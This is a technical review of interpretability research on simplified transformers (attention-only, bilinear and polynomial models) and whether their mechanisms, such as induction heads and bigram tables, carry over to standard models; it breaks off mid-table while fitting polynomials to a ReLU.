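Removing all the MLPs from a model reduces its number of weights, its computation and its number of layers at once. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects by comparing an attention-only model, with 20 layers and 24 million weights, with three standard designs. All the models trained on 105 billion tokens of synthetic text rich in worked reasoning, and the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for models with and without MLPs.

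| Standard model matched on | Attention layers | Weights | Its lead in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 4 | 24 million | 0.006 nats |
| Training computation | 9 | 43 million | 0.26 nats |
| Number of attention layers | 20 | 87 million | 0.47 nats |

Deleting the MLPs and changing nothing else raises the loss by 0.47 nats, which means that the probability of the correct token falls by about 37% on (geometric) average. But using the freed weights for more attention layers closes almost the whole gap. The figure of 0.006 comes from two pairs of runs that agreed closely. In a third pair, the standard model became unstable near the end of training and finished behind the attention-only model. The gap at equal weights also shrank with longer training, from 0.046 nats at 5 billion tokens to 0.019 at 30 billion.

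Comparing models with the same number of weights favors the attention-only model, which needs about twice as much computation per token. For interpretability, its extra depth is a bigger drawback. With 8 heads in each of 20 layers, path expansion gives $9^{20}$ terms, or about 12 quintillion. The attention-only models that keep up with standard ones therefore have far more terms than the one- and two-layer models whose tables people have read.

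The attention-only model loses most when predicting with little context. Each document in the training collection has a question, a reasoning trace and an answer. At the end of training, the model was slightly ahead on traces and answers but 0.038 nats behind on questions, which have little text before them. A plausible reason is that a softmax head at the first position of a text can attend only to that position, with a weight of exactly 1, so each layer multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix. Apart from one rescaling per layer from normalisation, all 20 layers amount to a single matrix, much like the word-pair table of a model with no layers. An MLP can compute a nonlinear function of the first token alone.

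Ndubuaku and colleagues describe what a model loses without MLPs as recall from its weights, which fits other work that treats MLPs as a store of facts. Some of their results support this. On SciQ, a set of science questions that come with a passage containing the answer, the attention-only model scored 74% and a standard model with the same number of weights scored 66%. On Lambada, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, the standard model scored 13% and the attention-only model 11%. Before training a pair of models on educational web pages, where more of the text depends on outside knowledge, the researchers predicted a gap of 0.02 to 0.05 nats between them, and they measured 0.040.

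Other results fit less well with the idea that the attention-only model is worse at remembering facts. The researchers had predicted that the gap would be largest on answers to memorisation exercises, but the attention-only model did better on those, though both models had already seen nearly all of the documents in that sample. The order on Lambada reversed in the models trained on web pages. The 87-million-weight standard model, which had by far the lowest loss, did no better on Lambada than the attention-only one. It is safer to say that the attention-only model is worse when there is little context. All the models are too small for harder knowledge tests and score at chance on them.

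Normalisation mattered more than expected. Without normalisation of queries and keys, the attention-only model's training broke down at its usual learning rate. Researchers can remove other normalisation layers from a trained model with little loss in performance, as Heimersheim did with GPT-2, but a model that never had them must remain stable throughout training.

### How depth makes up for missing parts

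Theory gives a more exact account of what extra layers do for an attention-only model. In a Markov source of order $k$, the probability of the next symbol depends only on the last $k$ symbols. A model that doesn't know these probabilities can estimate them from the text so far:

$$\hat P(x) = \frac{\text{times the last } k \text{ symbols appeared earlier, followed by } x}{\text{times the last } k \text{ symbols appeared earlier, followed by anything}}$$

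For $k=1$, an ordinary induction head does this. For larger $k$, the head has to find places where all $k$ symbols match. In *Transformers on Markov data*, Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues prove that a two-layer attention-only model can do this if its first layer has $k$ heads, each looking back a different distance.

A model with one head per layer can use more layers instead. In the first layer, each position collects information from the previous one, so it covers two symbols. In the second, it collects from two positions back and covers four, and after three layers it covers eight. The number of layers needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of $k$. The theorem gives this number as $\lceil\log_2(k+1)\rceil$, but this seems to leave out the final layer that does the matching, because the formula gives one layer for $k=1$, while the researchers use two.

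A standard transformer needs only three layers with one head each, whatever the value of $k$. Its first layer packs the recent symbols into one vector by adding them up with weights that double at each step, like binary digits. Take two symbols, A and B, and $k=2$, and give the newer symbol weight 2 and the older one weight 1. If the last two symbols are "AB", the vector is (1, 2), with A's total first. The head should now look for earlier occurrences of "AB", but the dot product picks the wrong pair:

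| Earlier pair | Vector | Dot product with (1, 2) | After scaling both vectors to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | (1, 2) | 5 | 1.00 |
| BB | (0, 3) | 6 | 0.89 |
| BA | (2, 1) | 4 | 0.80 |
| AA | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.45 |

"BB" scores highest at first because its vector is longer. Layer normalisation removes the difference in length, so the true match then scores highest. If the scores are large enough, the softmax puts nearly all the attention on that match. This requires high numerical precision, because the weights range up to a size that is exponential in $k$. *What One Cannot, Two Can* later reduced the number of layers from three to two.

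Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that attention-only models with one head per layer need at least $1+\log_2(k-2)$ layers for $k \ge 3$, assuming that every layer except the last attends by position alone, regardless of the symbols. For $k=8$ the minimum is four layers, whereas the three-layer standard models in their experiments learned such sources to a low loss. The first layer of a small model they trained did attend almost entirely by position, but a model with a more sophisticated mechanism could need fewer layers than the proof requires.

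These theorems assume softmax, so they don't establish what a polynomial model needs. A polynomial model can match pairs in other ways. A bilinear attention head multiplies two scores, and if one compares the latest symbol and the other compares the symbol before it, the product can be zero unless both match. A bilinear MLP can also compute the squared length of the earlier pair's vector. Subtracting this from twice the dot product gives "AB" a score of 5 and "BB" a score of 3. Without softmax, though, the head can't give nearly all of its attention to a pair whose score is only slightly higher.

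### Replacing the softmax

In January 2026, Riggs published the main test of bilinear attention in ordinary language modelling. He trained four models of about 500 million weights on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, one for each combination of MLP (SwiGLU or bilinear) and attention (softmax or bilinear). He counted how many batches of text each model needed to reach a loss of 3.0. The model with both replacements needed about 4% more batches than the standard one, and nearly all of the difference came from replacing the attention.

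His own estimate of the true cost is wide, from 15% worse than softmax to 10% better, for several reasons:

- The second set of query and key matrices made the models with bilinear attention about 10% larger. Riggs tried to even this out by comparing them with differential attention, a published design that also uses extra query and key matrices, but that model did so badly that he suspects a bug or poor settings.
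- He counted batches and assumed that each took the same time. In practice the softmax models ran much faster, because they used a highly optimised program for which bilinear attention has no equivalent yet.
- A fully polynomial model would also have to do without normalisation of queries and keys, the part that Ndubuaku and colleagues could not remove.
- At the size of GPT-2 Small, the polynomial variants did much worse.

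The poor results at the smaller size could mean that polynomial models catch up as they grow. Riggs thinks the more likely cause is his starting code, which others had tuned for softmax attention at exactly that size. One threshold at one model size isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Bilinear attention also removes a weakness of attention-only models, whose heads can only multiply the input by a fixed matrix at the first position. A bilinear head's output is a polynomial of degree 5 even there. Whether this helps with low-context prediction is untested.

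### Limited rank, and the cost of long texts

Softmax can produce attention patterns that bilinear attention can't. Let $A$ be the matrix of a head's attention weights, with a row for each query position and a column for each earlier position. The rank of $A$ is the largest number of rows of which none is a weighted sum of the others, so it measures how many independent patterns the head can produce. A bilinear head with queries and keys of width $d$ is equivalent to a head without softmax whose queries and keys have width $d^2$. Every row of $A$ is a weighted sum of the same $d^2$ rows, so the rank is at most $d^2$, or 4,096 for $d=64$. Squaring the score from one QK circuit, instead of using two, would lower this limit to $d(d+1)/2 = 2{,}080$, because nearly half of the $d^2$ entries in each query and key would be duplicates.

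The limit applies to the matrix before future positions are masked, because masking can raise the rank of the whole matrix. After masking, the limit still holds for any block in which every query comes after every key. One head can therefore pass at most $d^2$ independent combinations of earlier tokens to later positions, however long the text is.

Softmax has no such limit on rank, because the power series of the exponential contains terms of every degree. With $d=1$ and keys of 0, ln 2 and ln 3, softmax divides the attention among the three tokens in the ratios 1:1:1, 1:2:3 and 1:4:9 for queries of 0, 1 and 2. These three rows are linearly independent, so the rank is 3. In a bilinear head with $d=1$, the weight is $(q_1q_2)(k_1k_2)$, so changing the query multiplies every token's weight by the same factor, possibly negative, and the ratios between tokens stay the same.

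The limit means that a bilinear induction head of width 64 can match at most 4,096 different tokens without giving any weight to wrong ones. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens exceeds that, although several heads could share the matching and a little weight on wrong tokens may do no harm.

In return, bilinear attention can be cheaper on long texts. For $n$ tokens, softmax attention takes about $n^2d$ multiplications to compute the scores and another $n^2d$ to average the values. Bilinear attention needs only a running table of products, which takes about $d^3$ multiplications per token to update and another $d^3$ to read. The running table is cheaper when

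$$2nd^3 < 2n^2d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n > d^2$$

For a width of 128, the break-even length between the running table and softmax attention is 16,384 tokens if softmax attention also processes future positions. Efficient softmax programs skip those positions, which halves their work and raises the break-even length to about 33,000 tokens. At a million tokens, the running table would still need about 30 times fewer multiplications than these programs.

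It would also save memory on long texts. The table holds $d^3$ numbers, or 2.1 million per head, whereas a softmax head stores a key and a value for every token and exceeds that total after 8,192 tokens. Riggs's comparison at a fixed loss doesn't address how well bilinear models, once trained, use texts that long.

### Polynomial models for encrypted text

Cryptographers build polynomial language models so that a company could run a model on a customer's prompt without seeing it. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted text without decrypting it, but the usual schemes support only addition and multiplication. This rules out softmax, activation functions and normalisation in their ordinary form.

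Zimerman, Adir and colleagues (2024), in *PowerSoftmax*, replace the exponential in softmax with an even power $p$:

$$a_j = \frac{x_j^p}{\sum_i x_i^p}$$

For scores of 2, 1 and 1 and $p=4$, the first token gets 16/18, or 89%, of the attention, compared with 58% under softmax. As in bilinear attention, a score of −2 counts as much as a score of 2. But the weights still add up to one, which they don't in bilinear attention. The researchers could not train 32-layer transformers with an earlier design whose weights didn't add up to one, and they suspect that the missing normalisation made training unstable.

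The polynomial models had up to 1.4 billion weights and were trained starting from the published weights of Pythia, a family of standard models. On most tests without worked examples in the prompt, the largest model came within about 1.5 percentage points of the original (for example, 60.7% against 61.0% on Lambada). With five examples in the prompt, it scored 49% on Lambada, against 57% for the original. The polynomial models also had extra training, which may be why the smallest one beat its original on several tests. When models were trained from scratch, those with softmax generally did better, though most of the gap had closed by the end of training.

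The division isn't a polynomial, so after training the researchers approximate it, along with the activation functions and normalisation. One standard approximation is

$$\frac1x \approx \prod_{i=0}^{5}\left(1+(1-x)^{2^i}\right)$$

which has degree 63. At $x=0.1$ it gives 9.99 instead of 10. At $x=3$, outside the range where it works, it gives about −6 × 10¹⁸ instead of ⅓. Builders of such models therefore add a training phase that keeps the inputs to each approximation within a narrow range.

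Encrypted computation is slow. Zimerman and colleagues ran only their 70-million-weight model on encrypted text, and it took 93 seconds to process a sample of 128 tokens. The largest polynomial language model reported so far is a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) approximate the nonlinear parts of the trained model in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*. One encrypted evaluation takes about six minutes, compared with 28 minutes for an earlier system on the same hardware.

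A capable model can consist entirely of additions and multiplications. This is little help to someone who wants to interpret the weights, because a polynomial that closely approximates softmax or division keeps their complexity and has a very high degree. Interpretability researchers want models that use low-degree products throughout, and the largest published comparison of those is still Riggs's, at 500 million weights.

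Nobody appears to have published a scaling law for fully polynomial language models, meaning a measured formula for how their loss falls with size, data and computation. The nearest results concern models that keep softmax. Ndubuaku and colleagues found that the loss gap between attention-only and standard models with the same number of weights stayed near 0.02 nats as the models grew from 16 to 57 million weights, not counting embeddings, with 31.5 billion tokens of training. *Is More Data Worth the Cost?* (2026) varies the amount of training text for a small attention-only model with 2.4 million trainable weights. Riggs would put a few people on scaling laws if a hundred were working on tensor networks, but he counts four or five and would rather have them interpret the models. He doubts that anyone would deploy the architecture as a frontier model if it scaled 50% worse.

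## Which findings from simplified models hold in standard transformers?

A simplified model that predicts text rather badly can still be a good testbed, as long as standard transformers work the same way. The most direct check is to look for the simplified model's mechanism in a standard transformer. Researchers have found several of the same behaviours there, but often in a different part of the network or with less influence on the predictions than the simplified models suggested.

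### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues found that their two-layer attention-only models use pairs of attention heads to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeat what followed it. If this solution is general, transformers with MLPs and many more layers should learn it too.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for induction heads in 34 models. The small models had one to six layers, some with MLPs and some without. The full-scale models all had MLPs and ranged from 13 million weights in 4 layers to 13 billion in 40. The researchers couldn't trace the mechanism through the weights of models with MLPs, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. It must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that token's logit. Every model with more than one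 layer developed induction heads by this definition.

They also proposed, more ambitiously, that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They defined in-context learning as later tokens in a text being easier to predict than earlier ones, and measured it as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. This difference jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and the induction heads formed in the same period. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, the models became better at finishing the name "Dursley" once it had appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

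Two things can happen at the same time because something else causes both. Perhaps the models learn in that window to combine layers at all, and induction heads are only one result. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. Each head could mix the key at a position with the key at the position before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

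Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. In the text "fig oar tin fig", a value of 0.1 makes the key at "oar" 90% the key of "fig", so a single head can match the final "fig" to the key at "oar" without using an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models, which otherwise show little in-context learning, acquired it, and two-layer models acquired it earlier in training.

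The researchers also removed heads from the small models and measured the effect. In the attention-only ones, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads. In small models with MLPs the result is harder to interpret, because a head can also contribute through an MLP that combines its output with something else. For the full-scale models they had no ablations, and only 14 or 15 saved versions of each, which makes a coincidence in timing less surprising. They graded their own evidence accordingly:

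| Claim | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

Some induction heads in the largest model do more than copy. One also attends to the matching word when a sentence appears first in English and then in French or German. Another was tested on lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the line combines a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. These examples make it more plausible that induction heads matter in large models, but they were hand-picked, and the researchers could not work out how the heads match translations or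 categories.

Even plain copying can work differently across models. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second mechanism, which uses positions. When GPT-2 reaches the final "fig", an earlier head finds the first "fig" and copies its position, say 2, to the current one. The induction head turns this into a query for position 3 and so attends to "oar". The models that Elhage and colleagues studied can't do this because they never add position vectors to the residual stream. Anyone who searched GPT-2 only for the previous-token heads found in the small models could therefore miss this mechanism. The difference comes from how the models handle position, not from MLPs or size.

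The timing of induction head formation also depends on the training setup. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that longer contexts slow it down, so the number of training tokens needed is likely to vary between models.

### Learning a task from examples in the prompt

Most people use "in-context learning" to mean that a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which is more specific than a falling loss. For example, given "hot: cold, big: small, up:", the model should answer "down". An induction head that literally copies can't produce this answer, because "down" isn't in the prompt.

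Other researchers had found heads that seem better suited to this. Their outputs carry a compact representation of the task, called a function vector, and adding that vector to the model's computation makes it do the task without any examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 standard models of 70 million to 7 billion weights. To find the function-vector heads, they used this procedure:

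1. Average a head's output over many prompts for one task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts with the average in place of the head's own output, and measure how much more likely the correct answer becomes.

Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly separate. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both. But a typical function-vector head still ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile as an induction head, so removing the best induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors. Earlier studies had not accounted for this overlap. Yin and Steinhardt removed each kind while keeping the top 2% of the other.

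In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy on the example-based tasks only about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads reduced it much more. The gap grew with model size. In the 70-million-weight model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally, so a study of small models alone could not have found this difference.

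The same experiment gives Olsson and colleagues some of the causal evidence they lacked. On their measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million weights, although this gap narrowed in the larger ones. Repeated names and phrases are common in ordinary text, so copying them lowers the loss even if it does little for a new task. (Below 160 million weights, removing either kind had no more effect on this measure than removing random heads. That fits poorly with the small models of Olsson and colleagues, although sparing the heads that do both jobs may be part of the reason.)

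The two mechanisms may still be linked. Several function-vector heads behaved like induction heads earlier in training and then changed, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They speculate that induction helps models develop the more complex mechanism. The prediction that standard transformers contain induction heads has held up well, but the prediction that these heads account for most in-context learning holds for only one way of measuring it, and even there their advantage over other heads shrinks as models get larger.

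### Word pairs move into the first MLP

Attention-only models store many word pairs on the direct path, $W_UW_E$, so a standard transformer might keep its bigram statistics there too.

There is a reason to doubt this even before looking at any experiment. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so $W_U = W_E^\top$ and the direct path, apart from normalisation, is $W_E^\top W_E$. This table is symmetric. It has to connect "Barack" to "Obama" exactly as strongly as "Obama" to "Barack", though only the first order is common. Some other part of the model has to correct this. With an MLP, the current token can also act through

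$$W_U\,\text{MLP}(W_E\,t)$$

which depends on nothing but the current token $t$ and need not be symmetric. Pearce and colleagues read such a table from the bilinear MLP in their small story model.

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched for the bigram statistics in Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to a billion weights. They froze each model and trained a mask $M$ with one entry per weight, between 0 (remove the weight) and 1 (keep it). The training objective was

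$$\text{cross-entropy}(\text{bigram frequencies},\ \text{masked model}) + \lambda\,\frac{\lVert M\rVert_1}{|M|}$$

The first term favors masks that make the model predict like a bigram table, and the second penalizes each weight the mask keeps. By the end of training, nearly every mask entry is 0 or 1.

About 10 million weights were enough to approximate bigram predictions, whatever the size of the model. In the billion-weight Pythia, the best such subnetwork's losses on individual tokens had a correlation of 0.987 with those of a bigram table, compared with 0.632 for the full model. A subnetwork with 0.17% of the weights reached 0.959. MLPs held 82% of the weights in the billion-weight model's subnetwork, and the first MLP held more than any other layer.

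The first layer also changes what the residual stream represents. Chang and Bergen fitted linear maps from each layer's activations to the original embeddings and to the final activations. In the full models, the first layer turns the vectors sharply away from the current token and towards the next one. The bigram subnetworks often reproduce this turn, which suggests that they perform part of the full model's computation.

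The mask always keeps the embedding and unembedding, so every subnetwork includes the direct path. The figure of 10 million doesn't include that path. The experiment identifies what the model needs in addition to the direct path but doesn't measure how much the path contributes.

A more serious worry is that training a mask can create a mechanism that the model doesn't use. Drori saw pruning do this in weight-sparse models. Chang and Bergen found the same concentration in the first MLP when they searched a randomly initialised network, and random networks can yield quite good bigram subnetworks if given trained embeddings. Still, the correlations were lower without training, and removing the subnetworks from trained models badly damaged the models' predictions. But a network might also depend on its first MLP for many things besides bigrams.

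Transformers do contain a word-pair table, as the attention-only account claimed, but the table doesn't stay on the direct path when the model has an MLP that can hold it. The table also becomes harder to extract as training continues. In the billion-weight Pythia, the estimated correlation using 500,000 weights was 0.949 after 4,000 training steps but only 0.919 at the end, perhaps because later training reuses the same weights for finer predictions.

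### Two heads for a task that takes GPT-2 many

Researchers often compare circuits using indirect object identification, a grammatical task in which the model should complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". An earlier study found that GPT-2 Small solves this task with a pipeline of several kinds of attention heads, including backups that can take over when researchers remove the main ones.

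In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained far smaller models on a symbolic version of the task. Each input consists of a start marker, two names, one of the names again, and a final marker. The model must then produce the name that was not repeated. There are six names and no other words. A model with one attention layer, two heads and a residual stream 8 numbers wide got every sequence right, without MLPs or normalisation.

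One head was not enough. The rough reason is that a head that copies names makes the name that occurs twice the most likely, while a head that suppresses them makes names absent from the text more likely than either name in it. The trained one-head model gave each of the two names in the text a probability of about 50%.

With two heads, the model can add their effects. In the trained model, the first head's output pointed mostly towards the sum of the two names, and the second's towards the correct name minus the incorrect one. With invented numbers, the first head might add 3 to the scores of both "John" and "Mary", and the second might add 3 to "Mary" and subtract 3 from "John", leaving "Mary" with 6 and "John" with 0.

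Adhikari describes the second head as attending to the repeated name and to whichever of the first two names differs from it. The head can't follow this rule in every sequence, because in a one-layer model the scores of the first two names don't depend on the third. For a given pair of names, the ratio of their attention weights is therefore the same whichever one is repeated. The pattern in the average attention maps could instead come from a fixed preference for some names over others, like the opposite token rankings in *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*.

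The symbolic task is also much easier than the English one. The repeated name is always third, so a model could solve the task with one head that copies the first two names and another that suppresses the third. Without position vectors, the two-head model's accuracy fell to about 70%. There are only 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all of them, so perfect accuracy doesn't show that the model could handle a sequence it had never seen. GPT-2 has to find names anywhere in a sentence, recognise thousands of them, and use the same heads for everything else it predicts.

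Architecture does affect which solution a model learns. Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, and it used composition between the layers. Removing the first layer's contribution to the second layer's queries lowered accuracy by about 100%, and removing its contribution to the values lowered it by about 93%. The model with this design therefore solved the task with a two-step computation, while the other design used a sum of two heads. Both circuits are still tiny, which suggests that GPT-2's circuit is larger mostly because of the task and the training data.

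Adhikari draws a similar conclusion but goes further, suggesting that circuits in broadly trained models "may be overly complex due to multi-task pressures". The experiment doesn't establish that any of GPT-2's circuit is unnecessary for English sentences, because it changes the task, the training data, the depth and the MLPs all at once. Training the two-head model on varied sentences, or a network of GPT-2's size on the symbolic task alone, would help separate the effects of these changes. For now, the small model gives a lower limit on what the bare pattern requires, but it gives no reason to expect the same two heads in GPT-2.

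### Unused connections in larger models

Turner and colleagues' one-layer transformer has large virtual weights that never help it predict. If these weights exist because many connections share a narrow residual stream, larger models should have them too.

Anthropic researchers had looked for signs of this a year earlier. They sampled 1,000 transcoder features and about 150 million tokens of text, then checked whether the two features connected by a virtual weight were ever active on the same token. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share connected features that were never active together. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* attributes this observation to Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the appendix it cites describes a smaller research model with 18 layers.

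This tells us more when the source feature is active often. A feature that is active on one token in 100,000 appears about 1,500 times in such a sample. If a strongly connected target is never active on those tokens, the weight clearly does not have the effect its size suggests. A feature active on one token in 50 million appears only about three times, so the target's inactivity on those tokens tells us little. Negative weights are harder to judge, because one that always keeps its target switched off would look unused by this test, although the model may depend on it.

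The researchers measured no effect on the loss, and Turner and colleagues concede that the earlier work called these weights interference "without further evidence". In the tiny model they could supply that evidence by removing individual weights, but they don't expect their measures to scale well to frontier models. Reordering the weights by how often features are active together made the connections of individual features in the 18-layer model look more sensible. This could be because reordering removes interference, or because features that occur in the same texts tend to have related meanings, whatever their weights. Interference in large models is therefore likely but unproven, and nobody has a good estimate of how much there is.

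Comparing models trained from different random initial weights might be a test that takes less work. In the toy networks of Olah and colleagues, real connections recurred across training runs, but interference weights did not. Researchers could compare the weights between tokens and logits directly in standard models. To compare weights between features, they would first have to match the features of one model to those of the other.

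*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) suggests that applying what is learned from one trained copy of a model to another may not be difficult. McCann started with a two-layer transformer of about 104,000 weights trained on brackets, then studied nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random weights. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than guessing their average would. After a single rotation of the activations, it did almost as well as on the copy it was trained on.

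A rotation is what one would expect if the models compute similar things in different coordinates. Suppose one layer writes to the residual stream with $W_1$ and a later one reads from it with $W_2$. Rotating the stream by $R$ replaces these with $RW_1$ and $W_2R^\top$, and the virtual weights are unchanged:

$$(W_2R^\top)(RW_1) = W_2W_1$$

Such a rotation changes individual activations but not the tables used in the path expansion, so virtual weights are better than raw activations for comparing models.

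However, the result needs independent replication, because two of the findings McCann reports are hard to reconcile. The rotations look random, yet the autoencoders' feature directions match closely before any rotation, with average cosine similarities above 0.9. In 512 dimensions, a randomly rotated direction should have a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 to the original. Perhaps the autoencoders began from the same random directions and stayed close to them. Not every result from the small model carried over to Pythia, either. Some steering vectors transferred cleanly between copies of the small model but consistently had the opposite of the intended effect between copies of Pythia.

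### Following training stages up to a billion weights

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues used a measure of complexity to track how the heads in a two-layer attention-only transformer specialized during training. The measure comes from singular learning theory, which studies how the loss changes when a network's weights move away from their trained values. If it also works in large models, researchers could detect a new mechanism as it forms, without first finding its circuit.

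The measure is called the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$. Near the trained weights, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly like $\epsilon^\lambda$ as $\epsilon$ gets smaller. If changing a single weight by $w$ raises the loss by $w^2$, the weight can move between $-\sqrt\epsilon$ and $\sqrt\epsilon$, so $\lambda = \frac12$. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing. Two weights that matter only through their sum, so that the loss rises by $(u+v)^2$, together add ½, because a change in one can offset a change in the other. So $\lambda$ is roughly half the number of independent constraints the data put on the weights.

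Researchers first used the coefficient to mark stages of learning in small transformers, and have since applied it to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a reward model (a model that scores answers) with 9 billion. Susceptibilities, a related set of measures, track how parts of a model respond when the mix of text changes slightly. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) points out that researchers could check the measure in small models against attention heads whose functions they already knew, but had no such reference in the large ones.

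Ji and colleagues therefore first used standard methods to find a circuit in a Pythia model with a billion weights. The task was to close nested brackets of several kinds in the right order. The model predicts the correct closing bracket only about 60% of the time, mostly because it opens another bracket instead. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs. Removing the directions that represent which brackets are still open lowered accuracy from 61% to 15%, while removing random directions had little effect.

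Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the usual way of estimating $\lambda$, which takes random steps away from the trained weights and averages the loss. At this scale, the steps moved individual weights by several times their typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer described the neighbourhood of the trained model. They therefore restricted the steps to a region where predictions stay nearly the same. They then compared the geometry with the effect of removing each component in all 154 saved versions of the model.

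At the end of training, ranking the components by the coefficient gave a similar order to ranking them by the effect of removing them, with a rank correlation of 0.64. Over the course of training, changes in a component's average curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises around its weights, had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing it. But the correlation was still 0.50 when the researchers replaced that component's own removal effect with the median effect across the model, so most of the correlation reflects a trend that all the components share.

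An estimate that counts constrained directions was more specific to each component. It followed changes in the removal effect fairly well for components outside the circuit (0.47) but hardly at all for those inside it (0.09). According to Ji and colleagues, a circuit component grows stronger along directions that the data already constrain, so its effect increases but the count doesn't. This makes the count less useful for monitoring a circuit's growth.

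Redundancy is another problem because the eight heads in the first layer can compensate for each other. Removing all eight therefore does far more damage than the individual removals suggest. The sum of their curvatures followed the sum of the individual effects (0.71) but not the effect of removing all eight together (0.03).

On brackets in ordinary text, the final correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.16. No circuit had been identified for those contexts, so the comparison is less fair, but ordinary text is where such a monitor would have to work. The methods run on models of this size and detect that training is changing something. They can't yet reliably identify which component is taking on a new function, whereas they could in the two-layer model.

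### Linear attention as a model of training

Some researchers simplify attention in order to study how training works, and don't need the trained model to be readable. Linear attention drops the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights:

$$\text{out}_i = \sum_{j\le i}(q_i\cdot k_j)\,v_j$$

Linear attention, which omits the softmax, outputs a polynomial of degree 3, compared with degree 5 for bilinear attention. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues argued in 2023 that shallow transformers with linear attention are a realistic model of transformer optimisation. When trained on small regression problems, these models showed several features known from ordinary transformers. For example, Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, worked much better than plain gradient descent, and the random error in the gradients had unusually many extreme values. Since these features appeared without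 softmax, it isn't needed to produce them.

This supports using linear attention to study why some optimisers work better than others. It is weaker evidence about language models, because regression problems contain no words, grammar or repeated phrases.

Softmax also affects training in a way that linear attention can't reproduce. If a softmax head gives a token the weight $a$, raising that token's score changes the weight at the rate $a(1-a)$. The rate is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5 but only about 0.03 at 0.97, so a head that puts nearly all its weight on one token changes slowly. In linear attention the rate is always 1, and nothing limits the size of the weights. This may matter more in deep models, such as those Zimerman and colleagues could not train when the attention weights didn't add up to one.

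The sudden formation of induction heads would be a more demanding test. It is visible in the loss curves of ordinary language models of very different sizes, so one could train two models on the same text, identical except that one uses softmax attention and the other linear attention, and check whether induction heads form suddenly in both and at the same point in training.

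## Can a standard transformer be converted into a simpler one?

Researchers can approximate or retrain a standard transformer until the simpler mathematics applies to it, instead of searching it for mechanisms found in a simplified model. An explanation of the converted model also explains the original, provided the conversion preserves both the predictions and how the model reaches them.

### Fitting a polynomial to an MLP

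One option is to find the polynomial closest to a trained MLP, without retraining the MLP. No polynomial matches a ReLU everywhere, so "closest" has to be defined relative to particular inputs. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, or a mixture of several, and minimise the average squared error. The polynomial's coefficients can then be calculated from formulas, so in principle the conversion needs no training.

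Take a single ReLU whose input $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The line $ax+b$ with the smallest average squared error has

$$a = \frac{\text{Cov}(\text{ReLU}(x),\,x)}{\text{Var}(x)}, \qquad b = \mathbb{E}[\text{ReLU}(x)] - a\,\mathbb{E}[x]$$

Here this reduces to $a = \mathbb{E}[x\,\text{ReLU}(x)]$ and $b = \mathbb{E}[\text{ReLU}(x)]$. The product $x\,\text{ReLU}(x)$ equals $x^2$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Since $x^2$ averages 1 and the distribution is symmetric, $a$ is ½. The other average is

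$$b = \int_0^\infty x\,\frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dx = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.40$$

so the best line is $x/2 + 1/\sqrt{2\pi}$. For a quadratic fit, one adds a multiple of $x^2-1$, which averages zero and is uncorrelated with $x$, so the linear part stays the same. The best multiple is $1/(2\sqrt{2\pi})$, or about 0.20, which gives

$$\text{ReLU}(x) \approx \frac{x}{2} + \frac{x^2+1}{2\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

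| $x$ | ReLU | Best line | Best quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | −2.10 | 2.69 |
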